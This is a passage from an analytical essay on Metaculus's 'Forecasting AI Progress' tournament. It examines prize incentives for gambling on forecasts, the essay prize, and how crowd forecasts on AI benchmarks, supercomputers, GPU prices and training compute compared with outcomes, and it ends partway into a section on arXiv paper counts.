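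The usual reply, that these tricks stop working over enough questions because the gambles average out, holds only if the outcomes are largely independent. In the earlier example, the narrow forecaster beats the wide one on a third of questions. Over 24 independent questions, he would have almost no chance of finishing ahead of her. But if the outcomes were either all close to the median or all far from it, he would still finish ahead a third of the time.

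The tournament fell between these extremes because many of its outcomes were related. Suppose a participant expected moderate progress but shifted all her benchmark forecasts upwards. If progress turned out to be fast, she would gain on most of those questions and might win several prizes, including the Bayes Prize. If progress was slow, she would drop down the rankings and win nothing, but most participants won nothing anyway.

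To estimate how much a gambler might gain, Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest that happens to resemble one round of the tournament. It had 100 players, 30 continuous questions and a reward for the top five. One player knew the exact distribution the answers would come from. Ten others were skilled but slightly off, and each of them drew a curve half as wide as it should have been on five random questions. Over 20,000 runs, the player who knew the distribution finished in the top five about 10% of the time, while each of the ten did so about 15% of the time. The ten had lower average scores, but their scores varied more, so they were more likely to get the unusually high score needed to reach the top five.

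These figures may not carry over to the tournament. The simulated questions were independent, and correlation between questions would make gambling more attractive. But the simulated players faced 99 rivals for five places, while in the real rounds only 20 to 25 people had answered every question. A strong forecaster in such a small field can often win a prize without taking risks. Sempere and Lawsen also found that distorting the forecast on a single question gained little once a contest had about ten questions.

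Having many questions doesn't guarantee honest forecasts, however. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that a forecaster who is far better than her rivals can gain by forecasting more cautiously than she believes, no matter how many events there are. In their model, for example, she knows that each event has a 90% chance, while everyone else knows nothing and enters 50%. With 32 or more events, she does better by entering 70% than by staying close to 90%. Moving towards her rivals lowers her average score but makes an unlucky defeat less likely.

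Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will report forecasts close to their beliefs if each thinks they could win and both are uncertain enough about the events and about how good the other's forecasts are. This fits the tournament better than the case of the runaway leader. All three rounds had closed before the first main date, so participants had almost no results from which to tell who was ahead. The final scores were also fairly close, with fifth place overall 14% behind first. But the result covers two contestants, one prize and independent yes-or-no events, and participants could presumably see the community prediction and so know roughly what their rivals thought.

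The top-five prizes therefore gave participants some reason to gamble, but probably not a strong one. Nobody appears to have published an analysis that looks for gambling in the individual forecasts. The very low scores at the bottom of the leaderboards show that some people were badly overconfident, but this could just as easily have been error as gambling.

### Other ways to pay forecasters

One solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues designed one in which honest forecasting is the best strategy even when events are correlated, and the most accurate forecaster has the highest chance of winning. But a worse forecaster can still win by luck. Their second design holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, it almost always picks the best forecaster,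 but it guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only if learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. The tournament's questions clearly don't meet that condition, so only the first design would have suited the tournament.

Sempere and Lawsen also recommend lotteries, compulsory questions and prizes that cover many questions. The tournament already used the last two, which should have made the Bayes Prize the hardest to win by gambling, but the overlap between the rounds weakened that protection.

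In April 2021, the month the Deep Learning round closed, Metaculus replaced rank-based prizes with a new system for later tournaments. According to Metaculus, everyone with a forecast received a share of the prize pool, and the share grew with their score and with how much of the time they had a forecast in place. This removed the sudden drop in prizes after fifth place, but it let people win money by copying the community prediction. In one tournament, a program that did only that would have come first and taken about 15% of the pool. In November 2021 Metaculus responded by hiding the community prediction for the first part of each question.

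Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score, which measures how much better she did than the others. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, this is "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Metaculus now typically gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others in the same tournament, especially those in question groups. Forecasting AI Progress had many highly correlated questions, and nothing in its rules suggests that they received less weight.

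### The essay prize

The Dreyfus Prize was for essays on the long-term future of AI, and entrants didn't need to have forecast in the rounds. Metaculus named it after Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher known for his criticism of AI. The organizers explained in Metaculus' *AI Progress Essay Contest* that a probability alone often doesn't show what is driving it or what anyone should do about it. They hoped essays could explain both.

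Metaculus promised in the tournament's rules to give more details when the entry period opened, which did not happen until 2022. Metaculus accepted essays from 8 February to 16 April of that year and kept the prize money at the original $6,500. Each essay had to include at least three forecasts from a list of related questions. The judges gave two-thirds of the weight to quality, which included use of the tournament's predictions, and one-third to relevance.

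Metaculus received more than 20 essays and announced five winning essays by four authors. Ege Erdil won twice, so Metaculus must have dropped or waived its original limit of one entry per person. In one of his essays, he modelled how quickly advanced AI might transform the world economy after widespread deployment, and estimated about three months. Marius Hobbhahn found that Metaculus users seemed to contradict themselves, predicting a gradual transformation when asked about the economy or science in general and a fast one when asked directly about transformative AI.

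Metaculus doesn't mention any of the tournament's own questions in its summaries of the winning essays. The summaries cover economic growth, the game StarCraft, protein folding and the arrival of transformative AI, so the winners seem to have relied more on economic models and on Metaculus's other AI questions. Because of the delay, essayists had the results of most of the six-month questions and some of the one-year ones, but the contest closed ten months before the two-year questions came due.

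## Questions on benchmark performance

Benchmark questions were the tournament's largest category. By June 2023 they accounted for 32 of the 69 resolved questions that Prieto analysed. They covered eleven benchmarks and two indices that each combined several benchmarks. For the single benchmarks, Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the state of the art, meaning the best published result as of a given date.

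| Type | Benchmark | What a system has to do | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | ImageNet | Name the object in a photograph, out of 1,000 categories | Top-1 accuracy (% of first answers that are right) |
| Image classification | miniImageNet | Recognize new kinds of object after one example of each | Accuracy (%) |
| Object detection | COCO | Find and name the objects in a photograph | Box average precision |
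| Segmentation | Cityscapes | Label every part of a street scene | Mean IoU (%) |
| Segmentation | PASCAL-Context | Label every part of an everyday photograph | Mean IoU (%) |
| Language modelling | WikiText-103 | Predict the next word in Wikipedia articles | Perplexity |
| Language modelling | One Billion Word | Predict the next word in sentences from the news | Perplexity |
| Question answering | SQuAD2.0 | Answer questions about a passage, or recognize that it holds no answer | Exact match (% of answers identical to a human's) |
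| Language understanding | SuperGLUE | Complete eight varied language tasks | Average score |
| Text-to-SQL | WikiSQL | Turn a question about a table into a query in SQL, a database language | Logical form accuracy (% of queries matching the correct one) |
| Atari game | Montezuma's Revenge | Explore a maze of rooms in which points are rare | Game score |

Intersection over union (IoU) compares the area a system assigns to a category, such as road, with the area that category really covers. It is the area where the two overlap divided by the area that either one covers. Mean IoU is the average of this ratio over all categories. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

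### The ImageNet question for June 2021

A typical example is Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be* (2020). Metaculus put the metric (top-1 accuracy) and the date (14 June 2021) in the title. Background information and the resolution criteria, which define which results count, appear below it. The question opened with the first round on 14 December 2020 and closed on 13 February 2021, with 74 forecasters.

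The community's median was 86.57%, and half of its probability lay between 86.46% and 87.05%. Forecasters could put probability above the range's upper limit of 95%, but Metaculus shows only 0.3% there. Metaculus resolved the question at 86.78% one day after the target date.

At least two models had beaten the June 2021 ImageNet answer before the tournament began. OpenCodePapers' *Image classification on ImageNet*, a public leaderboard, lists both from October 2020, at 88.61% and 88.55%. Metaculus must have excluded them, almost certainly because their developers had trained them on images from outside ImageNet. The question's fine print therefore probably ruled out extra training data from the start, a restriction that appears in the titles of several two-year questions, such as the one on WikiText-103. The restriction did not cover every benchmark, since Metaculus opened the COCO question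 for February 2023 to all models.

The exclusion made sense because, without it, a company with a huge private collection of photographs could take the record without having a better method. But extra data was also behind much of the progress at the time. Byerly and colleagues, reviewing the 40 most accurate ImageNet models, write that transformers, the type of neural network already dominant in language processing, had done well in computer vision mostly by using very large networks and amounts of additional training data. Forecasters were therefore predicting the best result under a restriction that many of the strongest systems did not meet.

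Forecasters could look up current records on Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their code and ranked results on each benchmark. Byerly and colleagues took their 40 models from its ImageNet ranking. But the top entry there was not necessarily the answer to a tournament question, because it might not meet the restriction on training data.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table gives the median of the Metaculus prediction when each question closed, followed by the outcome in Prieto's data. It leaves out COCO, where all three medians were too low. A dash means that no question for that date was among the 32.

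| Benchmark | June 2021 | January 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.53 → 86.78 | 86.91 → 88.30 | – |
| miniImageNet | 82.97 → 84.81 | 83.71 → 84.81 | 89.93 → 86.11 |
| Cityscapes | 83.34 → 84.30 | 83.41 → 84.40 | 84.00 → 84.40 |
| PASCAL-Context | 58.95 → 60.50 | – | 63.56 → 68.87 |
| Image-classification index | 115.47 → 120.87 | 123.46 → 123.71 | 130.87 → 128.94 |
| Object-detection index | 122.29 → 121.81 | 126.96 → 125.77 | 134.28 → 135.27 |
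| WikiText-103 (lower is better) | 15.76 → 15.79 | 15.71 → 14.80 | 15.73 → 14.80 |
| One Billion Word (lower is better) | – | 21.46 → 20.25 | 21.22 → 20.25 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 90.74 → 90.94 | 91.05 → 90.94 | 91.85 → 90.94 |
| SuperGLUE | 90.40 → 90.40 | – | – |
| WikiSQL | 87.83 → 87.80 | – | 91.60 → 87.80 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | – | 45,357 → 43,791 | 1,483,982 → 43,791 |

Including COCO, progress beat the median on 20 of the 32 questions, fell short on 11 and matched it on one. Counting outcomes above the 50th percentile instead gives 22, because Prieto's data put two more, for SuperGLUE and the June 2021 object-detection index, at the 51st. The object-detection percentile is probably a rounding or data problem, since that outcome was slightly below the median.

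Prieto concluded that the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks. This was clearest at the two shorter horizons, where progress exceeded the median forecast 14 times and fell short of it six times. In the two-year forecasts, which were for February 2023, it exceeded the median six times and fell short five times.

The January 2022 ImageNet forecast was only 1.39 points too low, but the best system made about a tenth fewer errors than the crowd expected. It got 11.7% of the images wrong, while the forecast implied 13.1%. The largest miss in percentage points was on PASCAL-Context for February 2023, where the record was 5.31 points above the median and well outside the middle half of the forecast (61.70 to 65.53).

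### The two indices

Metaculus created the image-classification and object-detection indices for the tournament and defined the formula for each in the question. The indices were already above 100 in 2021, and the range for the image-classification index in 2026 runs up to 350, so they can't be plain averages of percentages. They probably measure improvement from a starting level, perhaps giving more credit for gains near the top of a benchmark, where each point is harder to gain.

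The crowd did much better on the indices than on single benchmarks. The outcome fell in the middle half of the forecast on five of the six index questions, compared with five of the 26 questions about single benchmarks. If the crowd were well calibrated, about half of the outcomes in each group would fall in that range. Two of the single-benchmark outcomes missed it by 0.02 or less, but counting those as hits would only raise the total to seven out of 26.

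One likely reason is that an index averages out the sudden jumps that new papers cause on individual benchmarks. Forecasters also could not look up an index's current value on a leaderboard and build a narrow forecast around it, which may have helped. The evidence is limited, though, because there were only six questions, about two related quantities.

An error in one component of an index changes the answer. Metaculus now gives the image-classification index as 118.29 for June 2021 and 121.13 for January 2022, while Prieto's data has 120.87 and 123.71. Both differences are exactly 2.58, which suggests that Metaculus corrected one component or starting value and recalculated both answers. It also seems to have revised the object-detection index for January 2022 from 125.77 to 124.32.

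The dates support this explanation. In Prieto's data, Metaculus resolved these three questions in November 2021 and March 2022, but the pages now show the dates the questions were about. The revisions change the direction of only one miss. With the new figure, the image-classification index for January 2022 is below the median, so progress beat the median on 19 of the 32 questions instead of 20.

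### Forecasts too close to the current record

In the first round, the crowd often put most of its probability close to the existing record. On PASCAL-Context, the middle half of the probability for June 2021 lay between 58.94 and 59.01, and the outcome was 60.50. On Cityscapes, the middle half was 0.10 points wide, and the outcome was almost a full point above it. For six of the nine single benchmarks in that round, the outcome was better than the entire middle half of the forecast.

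Prieto suggests in his notes on individual questions that forecasters lowered their expectations as weeks passed without a new result. The clearest example is the image-classification index, where the crowd's first forecasts were close to the eventual answer but drifted down while the question was open. The lack of new results was weak evidence about what would come later, because machine-learning papers tend to come out in bursts around conference deadlines.

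The scoring did not encourage such narrow forecasts. Suppose a benchmark question has a range 20 points wide, and a forecaster sees a 60% chance that the record will stand and a 40% chance that someone will beat it by up to four points. She puts 60% of her probability in a slice 0.1 points wide at the current record and spreads the other 40% over the four points above. Her log score is 6.9 if the record stands and 1.0 if someone beats it. A rival who puts 95% in the slice and 5% above scores 7.6 or −2.0. He scores 0.7 more than she does if the record stands, but 3.0 less if someone beats it. His forecast has the higher expected score only if the chance of a new record is below about 18%.

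Someone beat the One Billion Word record a few days before forecasting closed on the January 2022 question. The Metaculus prediction, which relies more on forecasters with good track records, peaked very narrowly at the new figure, while the simpler community prediction was more spread out. Prieto infers that the top forecasters expected no further progress for the rest of the year. Perplexity then fell from about 21.5 to 20.25, so the forecasters with the best records may have made the anchoring to the current record worse.

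The Cityscapes forecast is harder to explain. Prieto found that the record implied by Metaculus's question description differed from the one on Papers with Code, and that the community prediction stayed below the Papers with Code figure the whole time the question was open. Forecasters may have anchored on an outdated number without checking the current record, in which case their forecast is weak evidence of how they expected the technology to develop.

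### Records that nobody beat

Overestimates of progress were more common in the two-year forecasts. The crowd expected the best SQuAD2.0 score to reach 91.85 by February 2023, but it stayed at 90.94. On WikiSQL, the median forecast was 91.60, but the best recorded result was 87.80, the same as in June 2021. On miniImageNet, the forecast was almost four points too high.

Seven single benchmarks have answers for both January 2022 and February 2023, and in Prieto's data the record did not change for five of them: Cityscapes, SQuAD2.0, WikiText-103, One Billion Word and Montezuma's Revenge. Only the COCO and miniImageNet records improved.

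AI probably kept improving on at least some of the five tasks during those thirteen months. A benchmark record changes only if someone tests a better system, publishes the result and meets the question's conditions. Researchers had less reason to test new systems on a benchmark once there was little room left to improve. On SQuAD2.0, for example, the best systems had already passed the human score of about 87. On the language-modelling benchmarks, the ban on extra training data also ruled out the large general-purpose models that most of the field was moving towards.

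The organizers could have anticipated some of this. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, which Stanford published during the tournament, has a section on harder tests beyond ImageNet and tracks the time and cost of training a system on ImageNet. Training time and cost can keep improving after accuracy levels off, so questions about them would have been useful alongside those about records.

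### The restriction on WikiText-103

Forecasters had difficulty even finding the current record on WikiText-103. In the fine print, Metaculus limited how a model could have been trained, but Papers with Code also listed models that broke this rule, so a forecaster who trusted the leaderboard could start from a perplexity that did not count. Prieto describes the January 2022 question as confusing for this reason. The group of WikiText-103 questions drew 34 comments, according to its Metaculus page, compared with eight on the ImageNet question for June 2021.

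The median final forecasts for the three dates were 15.76, 15.71 and 15.73, all close to 15.79, which was still the best qualifying result in June 2021. This suggests that most forecasters found the right starting point. But the medians barely changed with the horizon, which means the crowd expected almost no progress in two years. By January 2022 the best qualifying result had improved to 14.80. Forecasters may have spent so much effort working out which models counted that they gave little thought to the trend, though anchoring alone could explain the same forecasts.

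One Billion Word has a related discrepancy. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art language modelling performance on One Billion Word be* (2021) gives the February 2023 answer as 20.321, while Prieto's data gives 20.25. The January 2022 answer was also 20.25, so an answer of 20.321 would mean the record got slightly worse, which can't happen if the rules stay the same. The later question's title excluded extra training data and the earlier one's did not, so Metaculus may have applied a stricter rule to the later question.

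### Montezuma's Revenge

The game Montezuma's Revenge is difficult for AI systems because a player must do many things correctly before earning any points, so a system that learns from its score has almost nothing to learn from. Go-Explore, a method developed by researchers at Uber, addresses this by recording promising places in the game, returning to them and exploring from there. Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* reports that the method beat the previous record by a factor of about 100.

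Metaculus asked for the highest score on Montezuma's Revenge by a system "un-augmented with domain knowledge", meaning one without built-in information about the game. In a 2018 test, Go-Explore averaged 281,264 points with such information and 33,836 without it. The record without it was 43,791, which HyperAI's *Atari Games On Atari 2600 Montezumas Revenge* lists under a later version of Go-Explore. The next-best method on that list scored 21,565.

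The range for the February 2023 question ran from 43,791, the existing record, to 1.5 million. Nobody beat the record, so the answer was at the bottom of the range. The Metaculus prediction had a median of about 1.48 million, roughly 34 times the correct answer. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) shows that the community prediction had a median of 1.08 million, with 38.9% of its probability above 1.5 million. Yet the Metaculus prediction earned a log score of 5.34, one of the highest in the tournament.

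This was possible because the forecast had two peaks, one at each end of the range. Some forecasters expected no new record and others expected an enormous one. The true answer was at the bottom of the range. If the published log scores use base-2 logarithms, as Metaculus's points did, a score of 5.34 means that the forecast curve was about 40 times as high there as a flat line. A peak that high can hold little probability if it is very thin. At that height, a slice covering 0.5% of the range would hold only about 20% of the probability.

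The crowd deserved some credit for considering it quite possible that the record would stand. The median is also a poor summary of a forecast with two peaks. But the size of the score depended heavily on how tightly the software let people concentrate probability at the edge. For this reason, Prieto calls the equivalent score for January 2022 (6.82) "slightly fake".

The same thing happened on WikiSQL for February 2023, where the median was far from the actual result but the log score was still 2.47. The June 2021 questions on WikiSQL and WikiText-103 had log scores of 5.94 and 5.92, probably because their records also lay at the end of the range. These five questions make the crowd look much better on benchmarks than it was. The average log score is 0.79 for all 32 benchmark questions, but about −0.05 without the five, which is slightly worse than a flat distribution would have scored.

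Metaculus could have avoided the problem by splitting each question in two. It could first have asked for the probability that anyone would beat the record, then for the new record if someone did. It could then have scored forecasters separately on whether progress would happen and how large it would be.

### Papers with Code and the questions still open

Papers with Code reportedly closed in 2025, with several benchmark questions still to be resolved in December 2026. Volunteers have built replacements, including Papers With Code 2, from its archived data, so most of the older results survive. Later results are harder to find because someone has to submit them to a replacement site or Metaculus has to search the papers itself.

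Benchmark results can be hard to extract from papers. In *Automatically Extracting Scientific Metrics with LLMs*, Duan and Guerzhoy annotated 200 ImageNet papers by hand and tested automatic methods for extracting their top-1 accuracy. The methods made mistakes when a paper was vague about which dataset it used, reported the accuracy only in a table, or omitted it.

The replacement sites also make it hard to apply the rule on extra data. The extra-data column in Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on ImageNet* marks Microsoft's Florence model as using none, although Microsoft trained it on about 900 million pairs of images and text. The best result in Papers With Code 2's *Language Modelling on WikiText-103* is a perplexity of 13.11, from November 2023. That figure is for the validation text, which researchers use while developing a model, so it can't simply be compared with results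 on the separate test text.

Missing results would make progress look slower than it was, which would make the crowd look too optimistic. The indices are most at risk, because Metaculus needs a reliable record for every benchmark in them. Metaculus could also annul a question. In *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model* (2021), Matthew Barnett asked what the best score on the Penn Treebank, another language-modelling benchmark, would be at the end of 2024. Metaculus annulled that question, which was not part of the scored rounds, in January 2025. The date of the annulment makes the closure of Papers with Code an unlikely cause.

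Even with perfect records, the crowd will probably turn out to have expected too much by December 2026:

- The median for ImageNet is 93.7%. The highest score on the leaderboard Codesota's *ImageNet* is 91.0%, from 2022, and that list includes models trained on extra data.
- The median for WikiText-103 is a perplexity of 9.14, with half of the probability between 6.84 and 11.8.
- The image-classification index would have to rise from 128.94 in February 2023 to the median of 204. That requires about three times the monthly gain of the previous 20 months.
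- The object-detection index would have to rise about 1.7 times as fast as it did over the same period to reach its median of 188.

The crowd's forecast for the image-classification index also contains an obvious error. It gives a 3.3% chance to a value below 120, although the index had passed that level by January 2022 and the records behind it can only improve. Some forecasters probably never updated their forecasts before the question closed in 2025.

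In 2026 these benchmarks reveal little about the strongest AI systems. According to Codesota's *ImageNet-1k* (updated in May 2026), a meaningful share of the remaining ImageNet errors comes from images whose "correct" label is ambiguous. Top-1 accuracy also misses some progress, because when models trained on more data have the same accuracy as others, their mistakes are less serious. WikiText-103 is also a poor guide to the leading language models, because they are trained on far more text than the question's rules allow.

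Metaculus users have mostly moved on to newer tests. By mid-2026, a question about the year's best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, had 739 forecasters, compared with 78 for the long-range ImageNet question. Forecasters expected the best ARC-AGI-2 score to reach about 93%, which would leave little room for improvement on that test too.

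## Questions on computing power

Ten of the 69 resolved questions were about computing power, or compute. Six were about the supercomputers on the TOP500 list, two about the price of graphics processors, and two about the largest computation yet used to train an AI system. Lohn and Musser write in *AI and Compute* that growing use of compute was a significant driver of the previous decade's breakthroughs in AI. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* describes the effective compute available for training as the product of three things: how many operations a dollar buys, how much someone will spend, and how efficiently algorithms use each operation. The graphics-processor questions tracked the first and the training questions tracked the first two combined, but the TOP500 questions are harder to connect to AI.

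The table gives the Metaculus prediction when each question closed, the outcome, and the percentile of the outcome in Prieto's data.

| Question | Date | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Outcome | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total speed of the TOP500 (exaFLOPS) | June 2021 | 3.17 | 2.87 to 3.99 | 2.80 | 20 |
| Total speed of the TOP500 (exaFLOPS) | November 2021 | 3.95 | 3.47 to 4.47 | 3.04 | 7 |
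| Total speed of the TOP500 (exaFLOPS) | November 2022 | 5.42 | 4.72 to 6.17 | 4.86 | 22 |
| Fastest machine (exaFLOPS) | November 2022 | 1.28 | 1.02 to 1.49 | 1.10 | 28 |
| United States share of the total (%) | June 2021 | 30.28 | 26.03 to 36.31 | 30.55 | 55 |
| United States share of the total (%) | November 2022 | 38.64 | 31.64 to 45.74 | 43.74 | 69 |
| Graphics processors (G3D Mark per dollar) | June 2021 | 62.94 | 60.90 to 65.93 | 40.80 | 0 |
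| Graphics processors (G3D Mark per dollar) | January 2022 | 68.83 | 63.69 to 73.77 | 23.20 | 0 |
| Largest training run (petaFLOPS-days) | January 2022 | 16,229 | 8,407 to 31,621 | 13,542 | 12 |
| Largest training run (petaFLOPS-days) | February 2023 | 57,278 | 26,933 to 116,672 | 31,713 | 29 |

Two of the percentiles don't fit the quartiles beside them. The January 2022 training run lies between the 25th percentile and the median, so its percentile can't be 12. Interpolation puts it at a little over 40. The November 2022 total is just above the 25th percentile, so its percentile should be above 25, not 22.

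### Supercomputers

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed on LINPACK, a test of solving a large system of linear equations. Metaculus could take its answers straight from the published lists. When the questions opened, Japan's Fugaku held the record at 0.442 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second). Metaculus used that figure as the bottom of the range for the fastest machine in November 2022.

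The crowd overestimated the total speed at all three dates, probably because it expected machines faster than one exaFLOPS to arrive sooner than they did. In Metaculus' *What will be the sum of the performance (in exaFLOPS)*, the community gave a 21% chance that the June 2021 total would exceed 4 exaFLOPS, although the total had been only about 2.4 the previous November. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States have the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2022* lists several very fast machines that were on the way. Frontier was due for delivery to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2021, a chip shortage had delayed Aurora, and some observers expected three Chinese machines to be running in 2021 or 2022.

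Of these, only Frontier had appeared as an exascale machine by November 2022. TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) gives its speed as 1.102 exaFLOPS. Frontier determined the answer to the question about the fastest machine, supplied 23% of the total, and raised the United States share from about 27% to 43.74%. The three forecasts for November 2022 therefore all depended heavily on Frontier's appearance.

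These questions also depended on what countries chose to disclose. Prieto recalls doubts about whether China was reporting all of its machines. One unlisted Chinese computer as fast as Frontier would have brought the November 2022 total to 5.96 exaFLOPS and cut the United States share to about 36%. If such a machine existed, the crowd's median was too low for total computing power and too high for the American share, the reverse of what the recorded answers suggest.

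### Whether the TOP500 bears on AI

Prieto doubts that these questions are very informative about AI progress. As far as he can tell, TOP500 machines mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest, such as Fugaku, lack the graphics processors on which researchers train most AI systems. *Trends in High-Performance Computing*, from NCSES, the United States government's statistics centre for science, supports his point about simulations. It describes the top 100 machines as tools for weather forecasting, climate research, oil and gas exploration and molecular modelling. Lower down the list, it finds many Chinese machines doing routine work such as running web-based or back-office applications, so the total includes some ordinary business computing.

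The LINPACK test is also a poor measure of speed for AI because it requires high-precision arithmetic, whereas AI training can use less precise numbers that a chip can process much faster. According to TOP500, Frontier reached 7.94 exaFLOPS on a mixed-precision test, about seven times its LINPACK speed. A machine without hardware for low-precision work would gain far less, so two computers with the same LINPACK speed could differ greatly in how fast they train a model.

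The measure still has some merits. Every list uses the same test, so disputes about the answer are unlikely. Some of the listed machines could also train a leading AI system. At a third of its mixed-precision speed, Frontier could perform the 2.1 × 10^25 operations now attributed to GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023, in about three months. The United States share is also somewhat useful for policy, since the American government restricted exports to Chinese supercomputer centres in April 2021.

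However, the TOP500 list leaves out much of the computing that matters most for AI progress. AI companies train their largest models in private data centres and have little reason to interrupt that work to run LINPACK, the benchmark used to rank the list. Spending on those data centres could grow several times over without changing the TOP500 total. The six questions are therefore better evidence about publicly known scientific computing than about AI developers' resources.

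### The price of graphics processors

The tournament's two worst forecasts by log score were about graphics performance per dollar. The software company PassMark gives graphics processors (GPUs) a score, called G3D Mark, for how fast they draw three-dimensional scenes. PassMark's *Price Performance* divides each card's score by its lowest current price at affiliated retailers. Metaculus asked for the "average top" value on the chosen date, which suggests an average over the best-value cards.

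A shortage lowers this measure even if chips keep improving. Suppose a card scores 15,000 and costs $220, which gives 68 G3D Mark per dollar. If shops raise the price to $650, it gives only 23. That drop is about the same as the difference between the crowd's median for January 2022 and the outcome.

Prieto blames the price rise on supply-chain disruption after the start of the pandemic and on cryptocurrency mining. Manufacturers couldn't produce enough chips, while people stuck at home were buying more electronics. Miners used graphics cards to earn ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. As ether became more valuable, miners recouped the price of a card sooner and could outbid people who wanted one for games or research. Prices were still rising in November 2021, eight months after forecasters could last change their answers.

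The crowd's medians rose by 9% between the two dates, or about 17% a year. That wasn't especially optimistic about the technology. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, based on 470 processors released between 2006 and 2021, finds that operations per second per dollar doubled roughly every two and a half years, or about 32% growth a year. The forecasters' mistake was to give almost no probability to a large rise in retail prices, although cards were already scarce when the questions closed.

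Metaculus didn't expect such a rise either. Its range for January 2022 began at 40, so Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)* gives the official answer as "Below lower bound" instead of 23.20. The January forecast was much further from the outcome than the June one, but it got a better log score, −5.67 against −8.07. The community had put 2% of its probability below the January range, and the base-2 logarithm of 2% is −5.64, so the January forecast was probably scored on that whole 2%. The June answer was inside the range, at a point where the forecast curve was almost zero.

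These two scores pull the average for the ten compute questions down to about −0.6, while the other eight average nearly +1. The shortage is probably weak evidence about AI progress, because large developers mostly buy data-centre chips in bulk or rent them, rather than buying the cards with the lowest shop price. PassMark's ranking can also favour old hardware that has become cheap. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, raises this possibility about its data. A measure based on the rental price of data-centre chips would have been closer to what AI developers pay.

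The value rose again by the next date in the group, for which Metaculus gives an answer of 80.1, more than three times the January 2022 figure. The medians for the two remaining dates are 213 and 236.

### The largest training run

The questions about training compute were the most relevant to AI and the hardest to resolve. Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the "maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training an AI experiment" by each date. A petaFLOPS-day is about 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, took roughly 3,640 petaFLOPS-days.

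Forecasters had evidence for both fast and slow growth. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* reported an OpenAI finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. If that rate had continued from GPT-3, the largest training run would have passed two million petaFLOPS-days by February 2023. But *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* argued that the trend had broken down, with less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021. The crowd's median forecast for February 2023 was about sixteen times GPT-3's compute, which implies a doubling roughly every eight months.

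The January 2022 outcome of 13,542 petaFLOPS-days equals 1.17 × 10^24 operations. That matches estimates for Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021. The February 2023 outcome of 31,713 petaFLOPS-days equals 2.74 × 10^24 operations and almost certainly comes from Google's Minerva. Google made Minerva by training its language model PaLM further on mathematics and science. Training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, and the further training accounts for the rest.

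One version of the Metaculus page gives the January 2022 answer as 13,500, in line with Prieto's data, and another gives it as 321,000. The larger number must be wrong if the February 2023 answer of 31,713 is right, because a record can't fall.

The crowd's medians were higher than both recorded outcomes, by factors of 1.2 and 1.8, but these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the outcomes themselves. Developers often don't publish the exact amount of compute, so outsiders estimate it from the size of the model, the training data or the hardware. According to Our World in Data, even estimates labelled "confident" have a 90% interval reaching a factor of three in either direction.

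### What GPT-4 does to the result

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four weeks after the date in the question, but it had reportedly finished training the model in August 2022. OpenAI didn't disclose how much compute it had used. The answer to a separate Metaculus question, *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022), is 2.1 × 10^25 operations, or about 243,000 petaFLOPS-days.

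Counting GPT-4 would turn the recorded overestimate into a large underestimate. Its training run was nearly eight times the official answer, more than four times the crowd's median, and about twice the 75th percentile. If the forecast was roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, GPT-4 would be near its 90th percentile. The estimate of GPT-4's training run is uncertain too, but it would have to be more than four times too high for the crowd's median to have been an overestimate.

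The question's title supports counting it, because "ever used" by a certain date covers any computation carried out by then, whether or not the public knew about it. Metaculus had worded its 2019 questions on the same subject more narrowly, limiting them to "a published AI system". In October 2022 Metaculus opened another version, *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* (2022). Its title makes clear that the answer is an estimate, but not when the estimate has to be available.

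The recorded answer reflects what developers had disclosed. Metaculus had settled the February 2023 question by the time Prieto finished his analysis that June, and it did not settle the separate question about GPT-4 until 23 October. It could not have used the later estimate without reopening the February question.

Forecasters trying to win a prize had good reason to predict the largest training run that Metaculus would be able to find. The official answer may therefore be a fair test of what some participants meant, but it is weak evidence that they expected too much growth in training compute. Metaculus could have asked two questions, one about the largest run disclosed by February 2023 and one about the largest run completed by then, and waited a year or two to settle the second.

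## Questions on publications and the economy

Of the 69 resolved questions, 17 were about the number of research papers on a subject and 10 were about the economy. For the first group, Metaculus asked how many papers, peer-reviewed or not, would appear on arXiv over six months, a year or two years. The crowd overestimated nearly all of these counts. It did well on most of the economic questions, but its two-year forecasts of technology share prices were far too high.

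### How Metaculus counted papers

Authors who post on arXiv put their papers into subject classes, two of which match subjects in the tournament, "Computation and Language" and "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition". Metaculus (2020) used "Computation and Language" in the title of its six-month question on language, but wrote "Natural Language Processing" in later rounds. It probably counted the same class throughout, since the result for a year (8,066 papers) was about twice the result for six months (3,938).

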